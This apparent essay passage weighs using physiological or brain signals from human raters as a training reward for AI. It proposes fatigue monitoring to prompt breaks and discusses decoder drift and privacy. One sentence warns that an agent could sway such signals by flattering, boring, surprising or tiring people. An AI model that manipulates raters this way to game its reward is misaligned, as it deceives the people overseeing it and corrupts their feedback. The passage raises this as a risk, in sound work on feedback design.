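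A person giving a rating can overrule their first reaction. Someone annoyed by a correct warning about their medication can still mark it as helpful, while a decoder would detect only the annoyance. People can't easily fake bodily signals, however, which matters when a paid rater clicks at random. The signals are also faster to collect than ratings and don't require interrupting the person. But an agent can affect them by boring, surprising or tiring the person as well as by flattering them, and the decoder that interprets them may have drifted.

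This suggests a more modest use, in which annotators could keep giving ratings while sensors monitor them for signs of fatigue or inattention, such as the stronger theta rhythm that Cecotti and colleagues associate with tiredness. The signal would only prompt a break or a repeated question and would never be part of the reward.

Drift does less harm when a detector is used to prompt breaks for inattentive raters. Suppose 10 of 100 raters are inattentive, and the detector has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. It flags 8 inattentive raters and 18 attentive ones. Discarding all their ratings would throw out the work of the 18 attentive raters, but if everyone flagged takes a two-minute break instead, those 18 lose only 36 minutes in total. If the detector drifts, the breaks come at the wrong times, but the AI system still learns from what people said.

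Brain monitoring also has limited benefit. Ghafouri and colleagues found contradictory ratings even among people who passed attention checks, so a well-rested annotator may still have no settled opinion. Repeating a few questions would reveal this without a headset. Monitoring at work also carries a privacy risk because, as Bagley and colleagues point out, future decoders may extract information from stored recordings that current decoders cannot.
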